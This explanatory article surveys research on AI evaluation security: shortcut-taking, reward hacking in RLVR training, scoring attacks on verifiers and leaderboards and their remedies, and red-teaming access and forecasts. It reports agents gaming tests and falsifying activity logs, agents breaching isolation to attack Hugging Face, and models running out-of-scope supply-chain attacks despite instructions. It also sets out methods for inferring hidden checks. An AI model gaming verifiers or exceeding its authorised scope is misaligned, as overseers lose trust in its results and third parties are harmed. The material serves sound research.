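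Isomorphic testing scores the same answer again on a renamed copy of the puzzle. Train0 might become t1 and its car c1, while the colours and other properties stay the same. A rule about red cars still works, but an answer that relies on the name train0 fails because that name is gone. Helff and colleagues count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original puzzle and fails the renamed one. They need only the model's answer, not its weights or reasoning.

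On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 nano took 368 shortcuts and the full GPT-5 took four. GPT-5 mini took none at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle one and more than 80 at the highest. Some shortcuts were disguised as rules, such as the rule that a train goes east if it has any of a long list of named cars.

Helff and colleagues attribute shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers during training. None of the models they classed as trained without RLVR took shortcuts. But neither did two OLMo-3 models trained with it, and the researchers could only presume how OpenAI had trained its models.

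A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, changing only the verifier. With the ordinary verifier, the rewards for the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250, then separated, ending about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. With the isomorphic verifier, they stayed together. Because that verifier directly rewarded success on the renamed puzzles, the result shows only that training no longer favoured this shortcut, and the model may have had others.

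A model could also write a rule that lists every property of each eastbound train. This rule would still work after the renaming, because the properties don't change, but it would explain nothing. The new names also have to be unpredictable, because if the verifier always used the same ones, a model could list both the original and replacement names.

### A secret key for image attribution

Image generators leave slight regularities in their pictures, which a detector can use to identify the generator that made a picture. If the detector is public, an attacker can compute how to alter a picture so that the detector attributes it to the wrong generator. *SPRINT* (Yao and Juarez, 2025) publishes the method but makes each detector depend on a secret key.

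For each generator, the key selects 32 of the 196,608 colour values in a picture. A network trained only on that generator's pictures learns to predict those secret values from the rest of the picture. To classify a new picture, the detector runs every generator's network on it and attributes the picture to the generator whose network makes the smallest errors. Someone who knows the method but not the key can train a similar network, though it will almost certainly predict different values from the ones the key selected.

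Yao and Juarez's attacker knows the method, its code and the candidate generators, but doesn't have the finished detector, as an attacker in an ordinary white-box test would. Yao and Juarez treat access to that detector as a loss of the key and measure it separately. Attackers using a guessed key stopped a picture from being attributed to its true generator 0.54% of the time. White-box attacks on the seven public detectors succeeded 32% to 100% of the time.

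These figures compare attackers with different access, since those facing the public detectors knew everything and those facing SPRINT lacked the key. In a fairer comparison, the attacker knew nothing about any detector and trained a separate network on pictures alone. These attacks succeeded 1% of the time against SPRINT and 3% to 99% against the public detectors. SPRINT still did best, but its lead over the strongest public detector was much smaller.

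The researchers then revealed part of the secret. Removal means the detector no longer names the true generator, and forgery means it names one the attacker chose.

| Secret values revealed | Removal ASR | Forgery ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 32 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 8 of 32 | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 16 of 32 | 16.4% | 3.2% |
| 24 of 32 | 28.6% | 5.5% |
| 32 of 32 | 68.9% | 36.9% |

A small leak did little harm, but attacks became much more effective once half of the secret had leaked. Reporting the partial-leak results separately from the zero-leak result shows users how well the method works and how much depends on protecting the key. A new key would restore secrecy, but replacing the key takes more work than changing an ordinary password, because the new key selects different values and the defender would have to retrain the networks.

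Hiding part of an existing public detector worked less well. When Yao and Juarez concealed 31 of the 63 measurements one detector used, the success rate of forgery fell from 99.8% to 14.9%, but removal still succeeded 76% of the time. The detector's accuracy on unaltered pictures also fell, from 94% to 77%.

None of the attackers could submit pictures to the real detector and learn from its replies, so the results don't show how long the key would stay secret against attackers who could.

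### Finding the answers online

Keeping an agent away from the grader isn't enough if the agent can find the answers elsewhere. SWE-bench Pro consists of software problems from public projects, many of which programmers have already fixed. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a study by Cursor, which sells a coding tool. An auditing model read 731 records of Claude Opus 4.8 working on the benchmark at its highest reasoning setting. It classified 63% of the successful solutions as having retrieved the known fix instead of working it out.

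Opus usually found the fix on the public web. Less often, it searched the project's stored history for the later change that fixed the bug. In a related benchmark, an agent tried to reproduce a bug with the copy of the program installed in its environment. That copy already contained the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that someone had solved the problem and began looking for the solution.

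Cursor then removed the project history while the agent worked and blocked internet access except for downloading standard software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one percentage point, so the original environment had been adequate for testing Opus 4.6 but inflated Opus 4.8's score.

The 63% figure corresponds to about 55 of the 87.1 points, but the score fell by only 14.1, so Opus apparently didn't need to look up the fix on roughly three-quarters of the tasks where it did. Some of the drop may also reflect the loss of legitimate help, such as online documentation.

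Cursor sells a competing model, Composer 2.5, and promotes its own private benchmark, so it has an interest in casting doubt on public scores. But Composer lost more than Opus, falling from 74.7% to 54.0%. Jain doesn't report a human check of the auditing model's labels, so the 63% is less certain than the change in scores. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed later project history from the environments they distribute.

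### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answer keys. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. They had worked out how to produce the expected answers but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. Some also falsified parts of their own activity records, and METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI,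 relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report.

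## How much can an attacker learn from scores alone?

An attacker who doesn't have a verifier's source code can use feedback instead, just as score-guided attacks on image classifiers use scores instead of the gradient. How much feedback the attacker needs depends on how much information each score contains.

### Finding three secret checks

In the earlier example, a verifier always checks the same 3 of 20 properties, and the attacker doesn't know which 3. A blind attacker may have to try all 1,140 possible sets. Suppose instead that the attacker sees whether each submission passes and starts with one solution that has all 20 properties.

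Suppose a verifier checks three of a submission's 20 properties, and the attacker sees only whether each submission passes. The attacker can remove one property at a time, putting it back before removing the next. A submission fails only if the verifier checks the missing property, so after at most 20 submissions the attacker knows all three checks and can pass every time by faking only those properties. Removing several properties at once can shorten the search, but no method can guarantee to finish in ten submissions, because ten pass-or-fail answers distinguish only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases and there are 1,140 possible sets of three properties.

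The verifier's answers are informative because the attacker has a complete solution. Without one, the attacker can only fake three properties at a time, and each failure rules out just one set of three. But if the verifier also reports how many checks passed, the attacker doesn't need a complete solution. It can fake one property at a time and see whether the count rises from zero to one.

Someone who already has a complete solution gains nothing by cheating once, but the search is useful when the same verifier will grade many more submissions, as in training. The randomly drawn checks described earlier would defeat the search.

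### Guessing a leaderboard's hidden labels

Scores can also reveal hidden test answers. Suppose a competition has n = 10,000 hidden labels, each "yes" or "no". An attacker who knows nothing about the subject submits k = 1,000 random answer sheets and learns only whether each one scores above 50%.

1. A random sheet gets about 5,000 answers right, with a standard deviation of √n / 2 = 50. On average, its score is 50 × √(2/π), or about 40 answers, away from 5,000 in one direction or the other.
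2. The attacker flips every answer on each sheet that did not score above half, so a sheet with 4,960 right answers becomes one with 5,040. The sheets now average 5,040 right answers. The chance that a sheet is right about any given label is therefore 1/2 + 1/√(2πn), or 50.4%.
3. For each label, the attacker takes a majority vote of the 1,000 sheets. On average, 504 of them are right, 4 more than half. The standard deviation of that number is about √k / 2 = 15.8, so the lead is worth 0.25 standard deviations. In general it is worth √(2k/(πn)).
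4. The majority is therefore right with probability of about Φ(√(2k/(πn))), where Φ(z) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity is less than z standard deviations above its mean. Here Φ(0.25) is about 60%.

The attacker's accuracy on new data is still 50%, because the scores contained information only about these 10,000 labels. Choosing the best of the 1,000 random sheets would give only about 51.6% accuracy on the hidden labels, so most of the gain comes from combining the small amount of information in each score. Combining 4,000 sheets would raise accuracy on the hidden labels to about 69%.

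The attacker can write all 1,000 sheets in advance, so even a fixed set of submissions can reveal a lot once the attacker sees the scores. The fixed KernelBench submissions did not pose this risk because the attackers got no feedback.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe a similar attack that discards the low-scoring sheets instead of flipping them. They prove that its advantage over guessing grows at least in proportion to √(k/n), even if the reported scores are off by as much as 1/√n. They tested it on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. When scores were rounded to five decimal places, as they normally were on the competition website Kaggle, the final sheet's public score was much better than chance, but the sheet did no better than guessing on the other 8,000 labels.

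### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes Thresholdout, an algorithm that lets an analyst query a hidden dataset many times. The analyst also has a training set and may measure anything that gives each record a value from 0 to 1, such as whether a program labels it correctly. Thresholdout calculates the average of these values on both datasets.

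If the training set's average and the hidden set's average differ by less than a threshold, Thresholdout returns the training average, which the analyst could have calculated without it. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden set's average with random noise added and deducts one from a budget, B. It also adds noise to the threshold and stops answering when the budget runs out. The noise limits how much any answer can depend on a single hidden record.

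Programs that guess labels at random would score close to 50% on both sets. With a threshold of four percentage points, the attacker would nearly always get back a program's training score, and so would have no clues to combine.

The guarantee covers m queries, each of which may depend on the earlier answers. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true average as long as fewer than B queries have overfitted the training set. The hidden set must contain at least on the order of

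(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min{ B, √(B · ln(ln(m/β)/τ)) }

records. The number of queries appears only inside logarithms, so the analyst can ask a vast number of them if few overfit.

However, the constants in the proof are so large that 1,000 queries, with a budget of 10, a tolerance of five percentage points and 95% confidence, require about 69 million hidden records. Dwork and colleagues don't intend these constants for direct use, and they used less protective settings in their own experiment. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 hidden ones with random labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. An analyst who reused the hidden set in the ordinary way to select 500 useful-looking variables got a reported accuracy of over 63%. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting.

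The guarantee requires that the hidden records be independent draws from the population of interest and that the analyst access them only through the algorithm, but it doesn't require the analyst to be honest.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, releases a new score only when a submission beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old score. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a participant can make only a limited number of improvements, and the repeated scores reveal little.

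The Ladder aims to keep the leaderboard's best score close to the true score of the best submission so far. It doesn't give an accurate score for every submission. With a suitable margin, its error is with high probability at most on the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

In the example with 10,000 labels, going from 1,000 to 4,000 submissions raises this bound by only about 3% but doubles √(k/n), the rate at which an ordinary leaderboard's error grows. Blum and Hardt also show that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log(k) / n).

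One version of the Ladder sets the margin with a statistical test, and the proof does not cover this version. When it was tested against an attack adapted to the Ladder, the reported score stayed within the range expected from chance. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, it produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's method. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the result shows that the Ladder did little harm, but not that it helped.

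The Ladder also assumes independent hidden records and, in its simplest form, one account per participant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that if one participant holds M accounts, keeping the error below ε takes about M/ε³ records, ignoring logarithmic factors. Ten accounts would require about ten times as many records as one. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter variant that compares each submission with the scores at every rank and does not depend on how many accounts a participant has.

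### Why neither remedy fixes a faulty verifier

The error in a reported score has two parts:

reported score − true correctness = (reported score − expected score on new tasks) + (expected score on new tasks − true correctness).

Thresholdout and the Ladder limit the first part, which comes from overfitting to particular hidden records. A bug in the verifier causes the second part. If the verifier accepts empty answers, an agent that submits only empty answers will score 100% on training, hidden and new tasks. Thresholdout would find no difference between the training and hidden scores and confirm the result, and the Ladder would report it as a clear improvement.

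Limiting feedback can still slow the search for a bug. In the search for three secret checks, only three of the answers are failures. A verifier that stopped answering after two failures would prevent the attacker from finding the third check. But honest agents also fail, so the verifier would soon stop answering them too.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A developer can benefit from scores without attacking anything. On Chatbot Arena, people type a prompt, see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies had tested many variants privately and could choose to publish only the best result. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4, and ten from Google.

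The best of several noisy scores is too high on average. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. If the published margins of about 21 points are 95% confidence intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above its true value on average.

LMArena, the site's operator, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores have overlapping confidence intervals and differ only by chance. This is true but doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes the higher score consistently benefits from chance. LMArena also replies that any developer may submit as many variants as its capacity allows, but equal access would only make the ranking fairer, and the scores would still be inaccurate.

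When the variants differ, part of the gain is real, because the developer may have picked a better model. The Decoder quotes LMArena as saying it is positive if testing helps developers suit people's preferences. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. The gap may reflect both quality and luck. The size of the benefit is unclear from their simulation, because their summary gives about 100 points for 10 variants and their main text gives about 50 points for 20.

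Arena collects new votes for every model, so it has no fixed set of hidden answers for a developer to reconstruct. But developers can learn what voters ask and prefer. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise.

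Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting private variants, perhaps to three at a time. Another remedy would be to choose a variant using one set of votes and score it using a fresh set. Arena's April 2026 policy requires developers to confirm in writing that the model they release is the one they tested. This requirement prevents a switch after testing but doesn't correct for choosing the highest of many scores.

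### Learning a verifier's errors from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task several times, and training makes the rewarded responses more likely. Each attempt is a query to the verifier, and the reward is the answer, so the model can learn what the verifier wrongly accepts even if it never sees the verifier's source code.

Training also allows far more attempts than a typical test. An exploit that a model tries once in 10,000 attempts has a 0.5% chance of appearing in a test of 49 attempts, but would appear about ten times in 100,000 training attempts. Once the exploit earns a reward, training makes it more common.

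Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors in training. They conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can learn to trigger the error. Suppose a verifier randomly accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. A correct answer earns an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.2, so correct answers still have an advantage of 0.7. In general the advantage is

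J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of correct answers rejected).

In one experiment they describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards for 40% of the questions reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors. With half of the rewards reversed, J is zero and the model learned nothing. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, which the formula doesn't predict.

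Errors that the model can trigger are more damaging. Gupta and Joshi describe these results:

- Egashira and colleagues made a verifier accept any answer containing the word "python". The share of problems the model really solved ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. A trigger that worked only half the time went unexploited.
- Li and colleagues used a judge model as the reward. Training collapsed in five of ten runs on mathematics problems, and the model mostly learned to submit empty answers.
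- Khalifa and colleagues first trained six models on examples, of which 1.2% contained cheating. Two began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.

Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depended on how much a trigger raised the reward and how often the model used the trigger at the start. Initial use matters because a model can't learn about an exploit from rewards if it never tries it.

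Models do not always learn to cheat when their tests are flawed. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained the same small coding model on 250 short Python tasks with two sets of tests, the original averaging about 3 tests per task and a larger one averaging about 105. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points, but after 400 steps the two trained models differed by only 0.2 points on held-out tasks.

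Wrong programs passed the original tests from the start of training, and their share did not grow. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, so training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes instead of teaching new exploits. Almost half of the wrongly rewarded programs that Zhang audited had real bugs, but many of the others had failed the larger test set because some of its tests were faulty. Larger models or longer training might give a different result.

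### What rewards can't reveal about hacking

A model needs to learn only which responses the verifier accepts. The rewards don't show which of those responses are wrong, which a developer needs to know to detect reward hacking.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) consider a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. They prove that a monitor relying only on the training record cannot tell whether the accepted responses include hacks, however long it runs. Suppose the verifier accepts the same responses in two cases, but all of them are correct in the first and some are hacks in the second. Training never uses the true labels, so the rewards and the changes to the model follow the same pattern in both cases.

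A monitor can know that some responses are hacks without knowing which ones. For any accepted response, there is some case consistent with the record in which the monitor's guess about whether it is a hack has at least a 50% chance of being wrong. No automatic correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking fewer correct responses.

Monitoring can still be useful despite these proofs, because a person who reads a response and recognises a fake calculation is using knowledge of the task that the reward doesn't supply. Isomorphic testing also adds information beyond the reward, because it checks the same answer in a second way.

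A rising reward can hide falling performance. If the verifier accepts 60% of responses and 30% of those are hacks, 42% of all responses are correct. If it later accepts 80% and 60% of those are hacks, only 32% are correct. Hacking can also reinforce itself, because the model is pushed further towards hacking as hacks make up more of the rewarded responses.

Moya and colleagues demonstrated this with a small language model that had to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a misleading hint whose last two digits were correct. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

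They then audited accepted responses for correctness and used the results to steer training away from hacks. In the final test, 97.2% of responses were correct when they had audited every accepted response, and 95.2% when they had audited a random quarter.

This success came on a simple task with one planted exploit and accurate audits. The formal guarantee also requires the audits to cover every hack the model produces, and auditing a random quarter of responses does not do that. Such a sample could easily miss an exploit that appears once in 10,000 responses until training had made it common. A developer would also need separate held-out labels to measure how much hacking remained.

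## How do red teams use extra access to anticipate stronger attackers?

A red team attacks a system with its developer's consent, to find weaknesses before real attackers do. It usually has only a few people and a few weeks. Once the system is in use, thousands of people may attack it for years, with help from AI models that didn't exist at the time of the test. To compensate, the red team asks for advantages that outsiders lack. For example, testers who get the design documents on the first day don't have to spend months working out the design, as an outsider might.

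### Substitutes for time, numbers and skill

| Advantage for the testers | Later attackers it stands in for | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Inside information, such as code or design documents | People who slowly work out the design or obtain a leaked copy | How long the design would have stayed unknown |
| Safeguards switched off | People who have found a way past the safeguards, or who hold the weights and can remove them | How hard it is to get past the safeguards |
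| More attempts | A large number of people trying the same kinds of attack | Kinds of attack that nobody in the test tries |
| A stronger attacking model | Ordinary attackers, once such models are widely available | Attackers whose models are better than any that exist today |

Extra access is an imperfect substitute for attacker strength, even for the attackers it represents best. In the Terminal Bench experiments, source access made up for only part of the gap between weak and strong attacking models.

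Switching off the safeguards changes what a test measures. The chance that an attack through a protected model succeeds is

P(attacker gets past the safeguards) × P(model then completes the attack).

Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of getting past the safeguards, and the model then has a 50% chance of doing what the attacker wants. An attack on the finished product succeeds 1% of the time, while a test with the safeguards off succeeds 50% of the time. If someone publishes a reliable way past the safeguards, the chance of getting past them rises towards 100% for other attackers, and 50% becomes the better estimate of how often attacks succeed. This assumes that the model works as well after a jailbreak as it does with the safeguards off. A jailbreak that garbles the request might make the model less competent.

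"Safeguards off" can also mean several things. OpenAI guards against misuse for hacking with refusals trained into the model, classifiers that screen its use, and later detection of suspicious accounts and activity. A tester who switches off only the classifiers still faces the trained refusals.

### The case for white-box and outside-the-box access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that outside auditors need far more access than they had at the time. In most outside audits of leading models, auditors could only query the model. A model accepts so many possible inputs that the result of such an audit depends heavily on what the auditor thinks to try. The auditor also can't test an input filter separately from the model behind it, and a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without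 fixing the underlying flaw.

White-box access lets an auditor use gradients, as attackers of image classifiers do. It also permits latent-space attacks, in which the auditor changes the model's internal activations directly instead of searching for text that would produce them. Casper and colleagues regard resistance to latent-space attacks as stronger evidence of safety, because some failures are easier to find inside the model than through its inputs. A successful latent-space attack is weaker evidence that the model is unsafe, since the auditor might have forced it into an internal state that no text would produce.

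Auditors with the weights can also train the model a little further, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo most of a language model's safety training, so auditors can use it to find abilities that the model's refusals had hidden. Auditors can study the model's internal workings too. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model adjusts its answers to match its users' politics. Even-handed answers to a hundred test questions are modest evidence that it doesn't. It is much better evidence if no classifier can predict from the model's internal activity whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal.

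Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including documents, code, training data and internal test results. Auditors can use this information to focus on what the developer hasn't tested and to trace a fault to its cause. For instance, researchers with access to widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that earlier checks had missed. A model's source code counts as outside-the-box information, unlike the source code a program verifier checks, because the model's behaviour comes mainly from its weights.

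Nasr and colleagues later broke twelve language-model safeguards almost entirely without gradients, so gradients matter less for attacks on language models than Casper and colleagues' argument might suggest. There is stronger evidence that knowing the target's design helps an attacker, at least for defences such as MELON and for program verifiers.

### Keeping an audit secure

Developers worry that auditors will leak a model or the methods behind it. Casper and colleagues propose several protections:

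- The developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets auditors run white-box analyses on them remotely. The researchers call this "de facto white-box access".
- Auditors write their tests on a mock model and mock data, which they can inspect completely, and the developer then runs the tests on the real system.
- Auditors work at the developer's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear sites.
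- Contracts and laws bind auditors to confidentiality and forbid conflicts of interest, as they do in financial auditing.

Remote access is hard to design because an auditor may be able to reconstruct a model's weights from outputs that look harmless, such as certain products of the weights and the model's internal signals. Sharing a small subset of the weights is probably less dangerous. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure that lets developers object to particular requests and have someone else decide.

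### The case for black-box access as a minimum

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, start from the needs of a regulator who must audit many systems. They argue that every auditor should get at least black-box access, which lets the auditor observe the system's own behaviour. Other evidence is less direct. Biased training data, for example, suggests biased decisions but doesn't prove them. A black-box audit also works on systems built in different ways, needs no update when the developer changes the training process, and protects trade secrets. It costs less, so auditors can repeat it often.

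Cen and Alur agree that queries aren't always enough, because an auditor can't learn from them what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. To decide how much more access the auditor needs, they treat the audit as a statistical hypothesis test in which the starting assumption serves as a legal presumption.

Suppose a rule allows an attack success rate (ASR) of at most 1%. If the law presumes compliance, the auditor must prove a violation. Two successes in 30 attempts would be enough at the usual 5% significance level, because a system with a true rate of 1% would produce two or more only 3.6% of the time. The developer must prove compliance if the law presumes a violation, which at the same level takes 299 attempts without a success. Both calculations assume independent attempts by one fixed method, so they don't cover an attacker who searches for a better one.

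Casper and colleagues want high access for high-scrutiny audits, and Cen and Alur accept additional access when the question requires it, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur doubt that auditors often need the entire training pipeline, because a method that works across an industry can't depend on the details of each system. This is a good argument for routine checks of hiring software, but a weaker one for a red team looking for the worst failure of one powerful model, because that team gains little from a method that also works on other systems.

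### What outside testers received in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, some developers were voluntarily giving government testers more access than ordinary users have. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version with its protections running. It found two software vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless because of other security measures. It then combined them with an attack that hijacked the AI agent, and the whole chain worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone control the computers available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in.

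The 50% rate therefore comes from specialists attacking a real product whose architecture they already understood. Measuring how much that understanding helped would require a second team without the early access.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has gone further and tested models with their safeguards off. In September 2025, AISI described its voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security. Its larger tests in 2026 used cyber ranges (simulated computer networks for practising attacks) and other simulations, and conditions differed between tests.

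| Test | Safeguards | Internet | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two cyber ranges, July 2026 | Cyber classifiers off | On | Told which networks were in scope |
| Unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra, published September 2026 | Cyber classifiers off | Simulated | Told what was in scope |
| Zero Energy cyber range, published December 2026 | Safeguards disabled | Off | No login credentials, but more network access than intended |

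In the July test, AISI ran seven models 122 times. It left internet access on and switched the classifiers off because a capable human attacker would have internet access, and because it wanted to measure what the models could do. Some agents then went beyond the test. OpenAI reports that AISI identified 19 such events, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. According to AISI, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In one case, it says, Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack, which targets software that other people will install.

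Casper and colleagues had mainly worried that auditors with extra access might leak a model. In July, the danger came from what the models did with the access they had been given. AISI later tightened the security of its evaluations, and Zero Energy ran offline. An offline test is safer, but the agents can't download tools as human attackers can.

In September, AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack software outside the limits of a security exercise. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6-Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still completed some attacks on simulated internet targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. It often asked for permission first. An automated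 reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval.

These rates show how often the model both went out of bounds and had the skill to complete an attack, so a more skilled model that is equally inclined to overstep will complete more attacks. They aren't a safeguard's attack success rate, because no outside attacker was trying to misuse the model and the classifiers that normally block such activity were off. AISI also thinks Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs that it was in a simulation.

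OpenAI reports that in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6-Sol. This and AISI's seemingly opposite result can both be correct, because most coding tasks offer little reason to attack anyone, whereas AISI placed the models in a security exercise where attacking was part of the job. Either figure alone would give the wrong idea of how the models compare.

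AISI used information from earlier incidents to design its test, which gave it an advantage similar to the one that published exploits gave in the verifier experiments. It acknowledges that this approach finds failures related to known ones, and that finding new kinds remains an open problem.

### Forecasting from the number of attempts

A red team that can make a thousand attempts may want to know what would happen after a million. If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially with N. But a set of requests contains easy ones, on which an attack soon succeeds, and hard ones, which keep the average chance from falling as fast.

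Suppose the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average share of requests that survive N attempts is then

1 / (N + 1).

After 9 attempts, 10% of requests survive, and after 99 attempts, 1% survive. If every request had p = 0.5, only 0.2% would survive 9 attempts. A decline proportional to a fixed power of N, as in the first case, is called a power law. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hughes and colleagues found a power law linking the ASR to the number of jailbreak attempts, and that Schaeffer and colleagues explained how it arises from exponential declines on individual requests.

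In Luo and Han's results, the share of requests that Vicuna resisted fell slightly faster than in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while the share that GPT-4o resisted hardly fell. A curve fitted to one model therefore can't be relied on to predict results for another. Judge errors can also push the curve up, as with any repeated sampling.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast the risk from the most dangerous prompt in a large collection. For each prompt they estimate an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that doesn't produce the behaviour in a single try may still have a probability of one in a million, so testers have something to measure before they have seen the behaviour.

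Let pₙ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Jones and colleagues find that for large n

−ln pₙ = C · n^(−c),

where C and c are positive constants. They estimate the constants from the ten riskiest prompts in a small test and use the formula to predict the riskiest prompt in a larger collection.

Suppose the probability is 10⁻⁶ for the one-in-100 prompt and 10⁻³ for the one-in-1,000 prompt. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has halved, from −6 to −3, with a tenfold increase in n, so it should halve again with each further tenfold increase. The forecast is therefore about 3% for the one-in-10,000 prompt and about 18% for the one-in-100,000 prompt. Small tests would produce almost no failures, even though a prompt in the larger collection is forecast to work nearly one time in five.

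Jones and colleagues tested the formula on Claude models with prompts that asked for dangerous chemical or biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result from 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least three orders of magnitude. The forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time.

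Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

An attacker can also succeed by sending many prompts that each rarely work. If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful reply, an attacker who sends them all has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful reply.

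The study's largest forecasts covered sets of prompts up to 1,000 times larger than the test set. Deployed models receive billions of requests, so a developer would often have to extrapolate further. Jones and colleagues also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, and their simulated attackers didn't learn from replies, so the method can represent more attackers of the same kind but not better ones.

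Forecasts can help a red team decide how to spend its budget. Jones and colleagues chose between many prompts from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one, for the same total cost. Their forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

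### Forecasting from the attacker's ability

Panfilov and colleagues studied what happens as attackers and targets become more capable by testing more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models with four black-box jailbreak methods. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and a separate judge assessed all the replies. Before the tests, they removed the attacking models' refusals by fine-tuning those models on about 1,500 harmful examples, because a model that refuses to attack would look like a weak attacker.

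They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. If the attacker's score is a and the target's is t, both between 0 and 1, the capability gap is

δ = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t)).

The gap is zero when the scores are equal and positive when the attacker's is higher. The median of the curves fitted to the target models is

ln(ASR / (1 − ASR)) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

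When the attacker and the target model have equal scores, the formula predicts an ASR of 31%. Panfilov and colleagues assume that a skilled human tester would score 89.8%. The tester's predicted ASR is then about 64% against a model that scores 80% but only 11% against one that scores 95%, so human red-teaming would become much less effective as models improve.

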